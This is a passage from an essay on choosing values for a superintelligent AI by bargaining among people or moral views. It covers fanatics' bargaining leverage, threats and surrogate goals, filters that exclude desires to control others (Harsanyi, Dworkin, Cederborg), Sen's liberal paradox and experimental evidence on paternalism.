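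This is a reason not to assume that more thought would remove every dangerous desire, and an AI's designers couldn't easily check whether it would before they turned the AI on. But it doesn't show that fanatics would remain fanatics, because people could disagree forever about the best kind of future and still all stop wanting to torture one another.

### Whether moral theories have the same problem

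Cederborg thinks the moral parliament is much safer in its original use, for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person may give some credence to theories that conflict, but rarely to one whose delegates would want to hurt the other delegates. He accepts that such delegates would dominate the parliament if there were any.

But a theory gains this advantage if its favourite outcome is terrible by other theories' standards, whether or not it is hostile to them. Someone with 1% credence that God demands the torture of unbelievers would have a delegate much like the fanatic's, even though the theory is about people and doesn't mention utilitarianism.

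A person who is unsure of their values is protected mostly by their inability to bring about extremely bad outcomes. When Kira chooses her dinner or Jane chooses a charity, even the worst option does limited harm, so no delegate can gain much bargaining power by wanting it. That protection would weaken if the person were choosing the goals of a superintelligent AI.

### Threats nobody wants to carry out

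Someone who makes a threat proposes to do harm that they don't want for its own sake, in order to get a concession. Cederborg's fanatics would vote for hell even if nobody could offer them anything in return, so they aren't making threats, and Bostrom's ban on blackmail between delegates wouldn't affect them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss threats as the main danger to moral trade. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources to use for something he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade can agree that the deal did no harm.

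Even a few executed threats could destroy much of the value of the future. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. If 99% of resources produced good at +1 per unit and 1% went into harm at −100 per unit, the average would be −0.01 per unit, as in Yudkowsky's example. Threats that nobody carries out also do damage, because the victims hand over resources to prevent them from being carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right moral views would be less likely to make threats, and so could lose most of what they have to people who do.

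The damage depends partly on how a moral view adds up good and bad. On some views, there is a limit to how good the future can be, and harms subtract from the same total as benefits. If harms don't weigh too heavily, a very rich civilisation could produce enough extra good to make up for some threats being carried out. On other views, goods and harms have separate totals, and only the goods have a limit. Once the goods reach it, nothing can compensate for further harm, so the future could end up worse than nothing.

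Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it's worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice. They say they haven't studied the subject in much depth, and that others have published little on it, partly for fear of giving people ideas. They also doubt that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill points out that a group might change its values so that it really would produce what others dread. This blurs the distinction between threats and sincere desires. If an AI were to bargain from a random-dictator baseline, people would have a reason to make themselves crueller before it examined their wishes. Its designers would have to decide whether to count desires people had acquired to strengthen their bargaining position.

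### Making failed threats less harmful

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case risks from advanced AI, has looked for ways to limit the damage when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the Center's plans. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

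One example is a *surrogate goal*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. Suppose Bob lets an AI negotiate with Alice for him. He designs it to care about protecting animals, but slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the printing of a certain meaningless pattern. Alice now does slightly better by threatening to print the pattern than by threatening to harm the animals. Bob's AI gives in about as often as it would have without the surrogate goal. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she prints the pattern instead of harming the animals.

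The parties could also bargain as usual but agree that, if the talks failed, they would simulate the war and abide by the result instead of fighting.

Both methods leave the parties' demands and bargaining power unchanged, so the parties don't have to agree on a fair division, which is an advantage over Nash's rule. For the same reason, neither method protects Bob from extortion. The surrogate goal spares the animals if the talks fail, but Alice can still take as much from Bob as before.

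Each party also has to want to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three obstacles: the incentive to demand more, signalling aggressiveness, and choosing one improvement among several. Alice might demand more once she knows a failed negotiation will do little damage, just as a driver might take more risks after buying insurance. If one side wants to simulate the war under rules that favour it and the other side wants different rules, they face the same bargaining problem again.

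DiGiovanni reports that a 2024 paper written with colleagues identified conditions under which each party would prefer to take part. Their method leaves no party worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. The result assumes that the parties commit themselves independently and don't expect anyone who opts out to bargain harder against those who take part. Each party must also be able to verify how the others' commitments would have responded to different commitments. People can rarely check this, but AIs that could inspect one another's instructions might be able to. DiGiovanni thinks the result may hold even if one party commits first, but says this needs more work.

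Two AIs might also each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before either learns what the other has done, and the two demands can't both be met. Developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals by forbidding an AI from ever changing its values without human approval, because it then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency if there were no humans left to ask. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to leave the matter to them.

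A surrogate goal works on Alice because she never wanted the animals to suffer, so a harmless threat serves her just as well. It wouldn't work on Cederborg's fanatics, because they want the heretics to suffer and printing a meaningless pattern would give them nothing they want.

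## Rules that leave out desires to control other people

The designers of a parliament could deal with sincere fanatics by excluding some of their desires before bargaining begins. The wish to see heretics suffer is an extreme case of a *controlling desire*, a desire about how another person lives or is treated that goes against that person's wishes. Economists and philosophers proposed such filters, mostly to repair utilitarianism, decades before anyone applied them to AI, but they disagree about how much to exclude.

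### Malice

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's preferences, first replaced their actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible, which is close to extrapolated volition. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survived this correction. He argued that utilitarians help people out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. On his view, a sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his other preferences still count.

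The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians did not need such a filter, because in real life the suffering of victims would almost always outweigh the pleasure of their persecutors. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that this depends on how many persecutors there are. Suppose driving a family out of town lowers the family's wellbeing by 1,000 units and, through the pleasure it gives, raises each bigoted neighbour's wellbeing by 1 unit. With more than 1,000 such neighbours, the total favours driving the family out. Counting the neighbours' pleasure at a hundredth of its value would only raise the threshold to 100,000 neighbours, so Chang would not count that pleasure at all.

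### Preferences about what other people get

A rule that leaves out only malicious desires still allows favouritism. A white official might wish black people well but take more pleasure in the success of white people. Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader rule in a 1976 New York Review of Books essay on university admissions. He distinguished *personal preferences*, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external preferences*, about what other people should get. He would leave out all external preferences, including kind ones.

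In one of Dworkin's examples, a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Suppose 50 residents want to go to the theatre and 40 want to swim. Another 20 would use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 if the admirers' preferences are included. Dworkin objects that the theatregoers would then lose because other people think less of their way of life, and that this fails to treat them as equals.

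Dworkin called this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the admirers looks more like undercounting. The example supports Hart, since each of the 110 residents counts once when the admirers are included. Chang agrees that calling it double counting assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

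Dworkin also saw that the two kinds of preference can be impossible to separate. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own company, but he often has it only because he looks down on black people. Dworkin had in mind the University of Texas law school, which turned away a black applicant in the 1940s. The school could have argued that firms wouldn't hire black lawyers and that its donors would stop giving. Dworkin rejected both arguments because they depended on other people's prejudice.

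Chang accepts the distinction but thinks Dworkin applies it too widely, because Dworkin would also ignore personal preferences that rest on moral views. If someone enjoys spending Saturdays on recycling because they believe it is right, a planner who followed Dworkin would not count the recycling as a benefit to that person and might try to reduce it. Chang would count people's moral views where these views shape their own lives, and ignore them only where they concern how others should live.

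### Bargainers who take no interest in each other

In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain between rational people who take no interest in one another's interests. He knew real people aren't like this, but he made the assumption because he wanted moral rules that would bind people whether or not they cared about each other.

Affection can also put a bargainer at a disadvantage. Suppose Anna and Ben have to divide $100 and get nothing if they don't agree. If neither cares about the other, Nash's rule gives them $50 each. Now suppose that Anna values each dollar Ben gets half as much as a dollar of her own. If she gets x dollars, her gain is x + 0.5(100 − x) = 50 + 0.5x, and Ben's is 100 − x. The product of the two gains is highest when x is 0, so the rule gives Ben everything. If Anna instead resented Ben's dollars by the same amount, the rule would give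 her about $67. In either case, leaving out Anna's feelings about Ben's share restores the equal split.

This is a good reason to ignore how bargainers feel about each other when they are dividing something between themselves. It doesn't apply to their concern for those who aren't taking part in the bargain, such as animals and future people, because bargainers who cared only about themselves would ignore those groups' interests.

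### Limiting desires or limiting outcomes

Governments usually use rights to protect people from hostile majorities. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, calls rights an output filter because they block certain decisions whatever people want. He prefers an input filter, which leaves some preferences out of the decision. He argues that a state shows people disrespect when it counts a wish to degrade them, even if a right then stops it from acting on that wish.

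The choice of filter also affects bargaining power. If the designers of a parliament took the greatest punishment off the ballot, a fanatic's delegate would vote for the worst punishment still on it, and the other delegates would have to offer something to prevent that. Goodin points out more generally that perverse preferences can still shape the choice among the remaining options. An input filter removes the delegate's reason to vote for any punishment.

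Ordinary elections can't apply such a filter, because a ballot doesn't show why someone voted as they did. Dworkin therefore defends rights as a practical substitute for the filter. An AI that modelled each person's wishes in detail, as Yudkowsky proposed, could apply it directly.

Goodin wants to justify the filter from people's own preferences wherever possible. He argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the person's dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public respect for his victims, so a government that ignores his cruel wishes serves a preference he implicitly has. The argument is ingenious, but it works only for people who want to humiliate others. It doesn't cover a fanatic who thinks that heretics deserve pain, because his desire to hurt them doesn't depend on anyone respecting them.

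### Cederborg's rule

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes an input filter for an AI that acts on the wishes of billions of people. The AI would count a desire about a person, Steve, only if the desire is concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule would apply to desires about anyone else. Cederborg presents this as a large family of possible designs rather than a finished design.

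The rule removes the fanatics' leverage by leaving out the desires that created it. In the earlier example with 100 delegates, all of the fanatic's points came from the suffering of people who don't approve, so under the rule the fanatic's delegate scores every option at 0. The delegate gains nothing by voting for a punishment, and the other 99 have no reason to accept one as a compromise.

Real fanatics would also want things for themselves, and their delegates could still bargain for those. Suppose the 1% who wanted to create a hell would otherwise want all the resources for their own use. With the rule in place, the others face only a 1% chance of losing the resources, so an ordinary person's baseline rises from −0.01 to 0.99. The most the others would concede falls from the entire future to 1% of it.

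The filter also helps if the AI does nothing when talks fail. Under that baseline, fanatics who resented other people's happiness could hold out for half the galaxies. The filter would exclude their resentment because it is a desire about other people, who don't approve of it. Nash's rule would then give the fanatics 1% of the galaxies.

Cederborg's rule counts more benevolent desires than Dworkin's does, as some examples show. The Harsanyi column uses Harsanyi's original filter, although he accepted Dworkin's broader one in 1988.

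| Desire | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| That heretics suffer, out of hatred | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| That other people have a pool to swim in | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| That Steve stop drinking, for his health | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| That a friend get a job ahead of strangers | Counts | Ignored | Counts |

If a rule still counts people's wishes for others to do well, people with many admirers get more than people with none. That seems a much smaller problem than giving power to people who want to inflict harm.

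*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* generalises the rule to require that each person have meaningful influence over which desires about them the AI adopts. Cederborg argues that this influence is necessary for safety, though not sufficient. An AI that wanted to hurt someone could find ways around most limits on what it may do, so that person should be protected while the AI is acquiring its goals.

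Cederborg also argues that no AI can meet this requirement and still do what a group wants. He imagines a man called Dave who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, and they all feel equally strongly. They have no views about autonomy and agree on everything else. Cederborg thinks any AI that does what this group wants must change Dave, while any AI that gives Dave influence over desires about him must leave him alone.

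The conflict is real if "what the group wants" means the sum of everything its members want. Harsanyi and Dworkin would say it doesn't have to mean that, since both exclude some desires from their definition of a group's welfare. On their definition, an AI could leave Dave alone and still serve the group. But the group didn't choose that definition, and in Dave's case everyone except Dave would reject it, so the designers would have to justify it on other grounds.

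### Yudkowsky's three-stage fallback

Yudkowsky's fallback procedure discards parts of people instead of particular desires. He introduces it in the Arbital entry for the case in which 90% of humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves. He argues that the AI's sponsors would then have no good reason to defer to the majority. Treating the majority fairly would be unfair to the slaves. Overruling the majority would not betray the project's supporters, because the majority never supported it. The sponsors also could not regard the majority's verdict as wiser than their own.

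The contributors therefore vote on the result of extrapolating everyone. If they reject it, they vote on the fallback, which leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky adds two rules to prevent strategizing. The AI removes any worry about the contributors' vote from the people it extrapolates, so that those people can't adjust their wishes to influence the vote. The contributors must judge only whether the first result is too horrible to allow, not whether they would do better under the fallback.

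The fallback discards so little because Yudkowsky wants to limit the contributors' power. If they could strike out any wish they disliked, they would in effect be choosing the future themselves. He therefore removes only what conflicts with the reason for consulting everyone. If Alice demands that the contributors include the part of her that would ignore other people, they can reply that they are only treating that part as it would treat them.

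This answers Alice, but it doesn't show that leaving out some of her desires is fair. A thief can't consistently complain when someone robs him, yet the robbery may still be wrong. Alice's friends, who would consult everyone if they had power, could object on her behalf without contradicting themselves. Alice could also object that the contributors are excluding these desires because of what she would do with power she has never had. Her complaint is weaker because her wishes about her own life still count.

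A bigger difficulty is that the slave owners might pass the test. Suppose they would gladly consult every human being but don't think artificial people count. If "others" means existing humans, the fallback keeps the majority it was supposed to overrule. If it includes artificial people, the contributors have to decide which other beings to include. Adding animals might discard much of what meat-eaters want, and Yudkowsky himself wouldn't extrapolate the wishes of animals. The contributors could still reject the result and shut the AI down, but then nobody would get its benefits.

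### Hard cases

Cederborg admits that it will sometimes be unclear whether a design gives people the required influence. Difficulties arise when a desire concerns two people. Suppose Steve beats his daughter Sally, and the neighbours want him to stop. Their desire is about Steve, but it doesn't come from concern for his wellbeing, and he doesn't approve of it. If that were enough to exclude it, Steve could veto a desire meant to protect Sally. But if the desire counts because it is good for Sally, a fanatic could claim that his desire to punish heretics should count too, because it protects children from heresy.

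A sensible version of the rule would divide the neighbours' desire. Their wish for Sally to be safe would count as concern for her, but any wish to see Steve suffer would not count. Sally's wish not to be beaten would count in full. Steve's wish to be left alone would count, but not his wish to beat her. The AI would then have strong reasons to protect Sally and no reason to punish Steve more than her safety requires.

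**Paternalism.** Steve might insist that he beats Sally for her own good. A believer might sincerely want to torture Steve for a year to save him from an eternity in hell. If concern for wellbeing means having a kind motive, both desires count, and the believer gets back the leverage that the rule was meant to take from fanatics. If it means wanting what is actually good for the person, the designers need a theory of wellbeing, which moral views also disagree about.

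The designers could drop the exception for concern and rely on approval alone. Steve would presumably approve of most goodwill towards him, so the exception mainly matters when someone wants to help him in a way he would refuse. Mill held that a person's own good is never enough to justify forcing them. Harsanyi allowed some intervention, as long as the final standard is what the person would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. If approval means the approval of an informed and reflective Steve, friends could still count on the AI to stop him from drinking poison by mistake, and the believer would have to convince the informed and reflective Steve that hell exists. But beings who can't form a view even under ideal conditions would still need the exception for concern to protect them.

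In the earlier example, 5 delegates out of 100 protected animals by trading away their votes on other issues. Dworkin's filter would ignore their desire to protect animals, so they would have no reason to make the trade. Cederborg's rule restricts only desires about the people whose wishes the AI consults, so it would count both concern for animals and a desire to hurt them. But if the AI treated "nobody should farm pigs" as a desire about farmers, it would ignore that desire while still counting the farmers' desire to farm pigs.

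Extending the rule's protection to animals would exclude desires to be cruel to them. It wouldn't exclude a desire for cheap meat, which is about the eater's own dinner and harms animals only as a side effect. Future people are in much the same position, because someone can use up resources today without having any desire about the people who come later. The rule excludes only desires to control others, so it doesn't prevent harm from indifference. Beings without a vote need representatives, or a limit on what voters may do to them.

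Steve plays the drums at night, and the woman next door wants to sleep. Her desire is about her own rest, so it should count even though satisfying it would restrict Steve. Chang similarly allows a desire not to come across pornography in public to count, but excludes a desire that other people not look at it in private.

One way to test such a desire is to imagine someone or something else causing the same physical effects. If the woman would object just as much to an equally noisy air conditioner, her complaint is about the noise. Residents who say they oppose a mosque because of traffic are objecting to Muslims if they would welcome a church that brought just as many cars.

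The test is harder to apply to people who suffer from knowing how others live. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a minority is present upsets them. Their distress does affect them, and if it counts, almost any desire to control others can be restated as a desire for peace of mind. Chang suggests that Dworkin may need to restrict personal preferences to sensory or physical experiences. That would stop the majority from using its distress against the minority, but it would also ignore someone's grief at a friend's death. A narrower restriction would ignore distress only when it comes from disapproving of how others live.

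### Whether the rule can be neutral

Some moral views require people to interfere with one another. Anti-natalists think that nobody should have children, and some religious believers think they have a duty to suppress heresy. A rule that ignores desires about other people's lives leaves both groups with less to bargain for than someone who only wants to tend a garden. When the bargaining is between moral theories in one person's mind, the rule would exclude even more. Total utilitarianism is about everyone's wellbeing, so Dworkin's filter would leave its delegate with almost nothing to bargain for.

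Dworkin answered a version of this objection in July 1976, in a reply to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books. One reader had argued that the case for any welfare programme must depend on external preferences. Dworkin denied this, though he granted that nobody could be a liberal without having some external preferences. He objected only to treating the popularity of such preferences as a reason for a policy, whether liberals or racists held them. In his view, a welfare programme may be justified because it is fair or because it satisfies personal preferences, but majority support or opposition doesn't affect how just it is.

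The filter still disadvantages liberals less, because they mostly want people to be free to run their own lives. In his later argument, Dworkin accepts that liberalism can't be neutral about everything. Utilitarians weigh everyone's preferences equally, so they have to think a Nazi is wrong to want Jewish people's preferences to count for less. Dworkin concludes that they can't treat the Nazi's wish as one more preference to satisfy. Chang thinks it goes too far to say that counting the wish would be a contradiction, since someone can reject a view and still count the wishes of those who hold it. But a utilitarian who did so would make some people worse off to satisfy a theory that the utilitarian believes is false, only because it is popular.

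That is a good defence of the filter, but it makes the filter a moral commitment that someone has to hold before the bargaining starts. Dworkin could ignore popular opinions about justice because he expected officials to consider arguments about justice on their merits. A parliament that works only from its delegates' desires has no such officials, so his filter would remove concern for justice along with prejudice. Cederborg's rule suits a parliament better because people can still use their votes to help others.

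Cederborg's rule can fairly be called neutral between people, since it gives everyone the same protection, but not between moral views. An anti-natalist gets as much control as anyone else over desires about their own life, but may care far more about preventing other people from having children.

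## Whether negotiators would agree to give up control over others

If the designers of a parliament impose Cederborg's rule before the bargaining starts, an anti-natalist can fairly ask what gives them the right. The rule would be easier to justify if the parties would adopt it themselves. Many probably would, because people who want to control others usually have something to fear from being controlled.

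### Weighing control against the risk of it

Suppose each party wants to run its own affairs and would also like to run everyone else's. Each assigns a value of 0 to the outcome in which every party runs only its own affairs. Relative to that outcome, a party gains c by ruling the others and loses L by living under a rival's rule. Without a ban on desires to control others, it has a chance p of ruling and a chance q of living under a rival, so its expected value is pc − qL. With the ban it gets 0, so it should accept the ban if qL is greater than pc. Both c and L are on the party's own scale, so the test doesn't require comparing one party's gains or losses with another's.

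| Party | p | q | c | L | pc | qL | Accepts the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary party, equal rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Zealots, equal rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 | No |
| Ordinary party with 70% of seats | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | Yes, narrowly |
| Zealots with 30% of seats | 0.3 | 0.7 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 | No, narrowly |
| Zealots with 10%, everyone else tolerant | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | No |

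When the chances are equal, the test is whether L is greater than c, which it probably is for most people. Someone living under a hostile creed may lose their marriage, their work and their freedom to speak, whereas imposing a creed on strangers changes little in the ruler's own daily life.

A party with a majority has less to fear, so it has less reason to accept. If it has 70% of the seats and a single rival has 30%, it accepts only if 0.3L is greater than 0.7c, so L must be more than 2.33 times c. The ordinary party would accept because its L of 8 is 2.67 times its c of 3, but it would refuse if it had 73% of the seats. The zealots would accept only if they had less than 29% of the seats.

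These chances assume the random-dictator baseline, in which a party's chance of ruling equals its share of the seats. Under plain majority rule, a party with 70% of the seats is certain to rule, so it refuses the ban however much it would hate its rival's rule. The parties must also judge their chances correctly. If two equal parties each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each weighs an expected gain of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from ruling against an expected loss of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 from being ruled, and refuses a ban that would benefit both. Delegates who can count seats are unlikely to make this mistake, but people on the brink of war often overestimate their chances.

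### Controllers who have nothing to fear

The zealots in the last row face only tolerant people, so they would lose 2 points under the ban and gain no protection. They have no reason to accept it unless someone offers them something in return.

The other 90 delegates may be able to offer the zealots enough to accept the ban. Suppose the parliament must also settle another issue, on which winning is worth 5 to the zealots and 0.5 to the rest. The zealots expect 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from it. If everyone else gives way on this issue in return for the ban, the zealots gain 4.5 on the issue and lose 2 from the ban. The tolerant delegates lose 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the issue, but if they would lose 8 under zealot rule, the ban spares them an expected loss of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so both sides gain from the deal.

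The more the zealots want control, the more the other parties must concede to get a ban. If ruling were worth 50 points to them, they would expect 5 points without a ban and would reject this offer. Cederborg's fanatics gained leverage in the same way, so a ban that requires concessions still rewards people for wanting to control others.

The zealots would accept the ban without a concession in return once 8q exceeded 2, which would happen if more than 25 of the other delegates were ready to vote to suppress them. But tolerant delegates don't want to suppress anybody, and if they said they would do it unless the zealots signed, they would be making the kind of threat that Bostrom and Ord wanted to exclude.

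### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Two parties might each get some control over the other and both be glad of it, though the argument so far has treated control as a contest that one side wins. The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) gives an example with a prude, a lewd man, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it but would rather the prude had to. Holbo's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a retelling by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who explains that the lewd man hopes to corrupt the prude.

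Some invented scores fit these preferences:

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 0 | 0 |
| The prude reads it | −4 | 5 |
| The lewd man reads it | −6 | 3 |

If each man decides about his own reading, the prude doesn't read the book and the lewd man does, and they score −6 and 3 respectively. Both would score 2 points higher under a contract that required the prude to read the book and the lewd man to abstain, so that each followed the other's wishes about his own reading.

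Sen used the case to prove a theorem, now known as the liberal paradox, that no rule for collective choice can meet three modest-looking conditions together. The rule must work whatever people prefer, rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each, such as whether they themselves read a book. In the example, the prude's right puts "nobody reads" above "the prude reads", and the lewd man's right puts "the lewd man reads" above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd man reads", so every option ranks below another.

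The example is a problem for anyone who expects negotiators to ban controlling desires. If a parliament ignored what each man wants the other to read, the men would end up with −6 and 3, so both would vote against the ban. One commenter on Holbo's post creates the same problem by replacing the book with a ham sandwich and making both men Jewish or Muslim. One wants the other to find out that ham tastes good, and the other would rather eat it himself than see his friend polluted.

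Like the zealots, the two men each value control over the other more than control over themselves. The prude gains 6 from controlling the lewd man's reading and loses 4 from giving up control over his own. The lewd man gains 5 and loses 3. The contract is therefore like a contest in which each is certain both to rule and to live under the other's rule. If the prude lost 7 instead of 4 by reading the book, he would refuse the contract and have no objection to the ban. With two people and two decisions like these, Sen's example gives negotiators a reason to reject the ban only if c is greater than L for both of them.

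### Rights that people can waive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. In his example, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin would like to stay single but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If Edwin insists on his right to stay single, Angelina will use her own right to marry the judge, and Edwin will get the result he likes least. Gibbard's rule treats Edwin as having waived his right, and he marries Angelina. The prude would likewise waive his right, because if he refuses to read the book, the lewd man will read it.

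Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality — Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes this as a reformulation of the principle of liberalism that makes it consistent with Sen's other conditions. It also preserves much of the case for a ban, because the prude and the lewd man can accept a ban whose protection they can waive, and then sign their contract. Sen's example is therefore a reason to refuse a ban only if nobody can waive it. Cederborg's rule seems to allow waivers already, since it counts a desire about Steve if Steve approves of counting it.

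Sen doubted that the two men would sign. Someone can wish that another person lived differently and still think that this wish shouldn't decide how the other person lives. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) summarises Sen's 1976 solution, which builds on this idea. Sen imagined a "liberal individual", who asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with other people's preferences about their own protected spheres. One such person is enough to resolve the conflict over the book. If the prude stops pressing his preference for reading it himself over letting the lewd man read it, the two men no longer agree on anything, and each decides for himself.

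A liberal individual, though, has already given up the wish to control others, or at least the wish to act on it. His example shows that people with liberal principles would refuse the contract, but not that negotiators without those principles would accept a ban.

Sen's other doubt was about enforcement. Both men have a reason to cheat, because the prude would gain 4 points by leaving the book unread and the lewd man would gain 3 by reading it in secret. To enforce the contract, someone would have to watch the prude read and check that he was taking it in, and a liberal might object to this policing more than to anything in the contract.

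Holbo sees no threat to liberalism here, since two foolish people are freely using their right to make an agreement. A commenter on his post replies that the state would have to punish the lewd man if he opened the book a week later, and that no liberal state should enforce some voluntary contracts, such as those paying drug addicts to undergo sterilisation. Holbo answers that a state can rule out such extreme contracts and still enforce some stupid ones.

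Economists have also looked for limits on contracts that can be justified without liberal principles. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) tries to construct general rules for overriding voluntary contracts without giving up the view that Pareto improvements are good. Such rules could be based on how contracts affect other people. A single worker who lets an employer dictate her religion in return for higher pay may gain. But if the law enforces such contracts, employers may come to expect them, and workers who would never sign may find fewer jobs. Negotiators worried about this could reasonably make some protections impossible to waive, even though this would occasionally forbid a deal that would have harmed nobody.

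### Attempts to remove the paradox

Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights leave certain decisions to individuals rather than ranking outcomes, and that society chooses only among the options that remain. Later writers developed this idea by defining a right as a set of permitted actions, so the prude may read or not read, whatever the outcome. This is a more natural account of rights, but the two men still end up with −6 and 3 when they could have had −4 and 5. Gotoh and colleagues note that several versions of Sen's result also hold under this definition. They reject the proposal that people should trade rights after society has assigned them, saying that it doesn't deserve to be called a libertarian solution to the paradox.

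Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, trace the problem to the harm that each person's choice does to the other. One of their solutions gives a person the final say only when the choice doesn't impose a "strong negative externality" on someone else. In Sen's example, both men impose one. The lewd man moves the prude from his best outcome to his worst by reading the book when it would otherwise go unread, and the prude does the same to him by refusing to read it. The diagnosis is good, but the rule is risky for a parliament. If strong dislike of how someone lives can remove that person's right to live that way, people who intensely dislike their neighbours' habits would gain the control over others that a ban was supposed to deny them.

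The result also holds when people describe the options differently. The website Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung generalised it by allowing each person to understand the same events differently. Chung proved that individual rights can still clash with unanimous preferences, although some had hoped that this diversity of perspectives would soften the conflict.

*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) comes closest to the negotiators' situation because it considers rights that every member of a community has agreed to put in a constitution. Such rights can lead to a similar paradox, but if the drafters chose well which actions to protect, the conflicts will be rare and do little harm.

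For example, suppose the ordinary party expects 100 disputes with an equal rival. In 99 of them, c is 3 and L is 8, so without a ban it loses an average of 2.5 points per dispute. In the last one, it could gain 2 points by signing a contract like the prude's. With a ban that nobody can waive, it avoids losing 247.5 points and gives up a gain of 2. The argument works for people who don't yet know which disputes they will have, or who expect most of them to be ordinary ones. It fails for zealots, because they know in advance that c will exceed L nearly every time.

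In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that liberty and unanimity limit each other, and no longer tried to decide which should prevail. He said a good resolution has to take account of the trade-offs between them that people would themselves endorse. He also argued that comparing the strength of people's preferences wouldn't resolve the paradox, because a person's claim over their own life doesn't depend on whether someone else cares more. Vote trading in a parliament depends on how much each delegate cares, so the parliament would have to establish this kind of claim by some other means.

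### How people treat a power to restrict others

Whether real people would accept a ban depends on how much they value control over others. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) provides some experimental evidence. In laboratory sessions in Cologne, 303 people decided which options a later participant could have. One menu offered €15 in six months, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later. The people in charge could remove up to two of the three options. They could also advise against an option without removing it, and their own pay didn't depend on what they did.

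Participants who could restrict another person's menu removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient option only 5.1% of the time. About 38% never removed anything in the main part of the experiment. Those who did restrict a menu judged the smaller menu better for the other person in 65% of these cases and worse in about a quarter. One explained that he wanted to protect the other participant "from himself".

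The experimenters told the people in charge that nobody had tampered with their own choices, so q was 0, as it is for a controller with nothing to fear. The 38% who left every menu unchanged are therefore encouraging, because they gave up control without getting anything in return. The others show that a desire to control people needn't involve hatred or even dislike, and that many people will act on it when they lose nothing by it. But the stakes were a few euros, and nobody asked the participants whether they would accept a ban that also protected them.

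Two further findings suggest that some negotiators wouldn't agree to give up control over others. Participants who were more patient themselves imposed more patience on others. A rule that everyone must be patient would hardly bother such a person, so their L is close to 0 unless they expect someone with different ideals to be in charge. Participants also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. As a result, patient and impatient participants expected their restrictions to block other people's choices about equally often, although the patient ones restricted more. People who make this mistake will underestimate how much their rule burdens others, and perhaps how likely others are to want to overrule them.

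The people in charge let an impatient participant take about 31 cents more of his money early if he said he was happy with his impatience than if he said he often regretted his decisions. The difference is small, given that the early payment could range from €0 to €5, but it suggests that people's desire to control others depends partly on believing that those others would be grateful. Extrapolated volition might weaken this desire, since a better-informed paternalist would know when the other person was content.

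People who restricted others in the laboratory were also more likely to support taxes on unhealthy goods and limits on high-interest loans in a neighbouring country. Lighter drinkers were more supportive of higher alcohol taxes there. Here too, the rules would never apply to the participants themselves.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Offering zealots votes on other issues in return for accepting a ban works only if they are willing to trade. Zealots who believe that God requires them to suppress heresy may think they have no right to trade that duty away, and may see the offer as a bribe.

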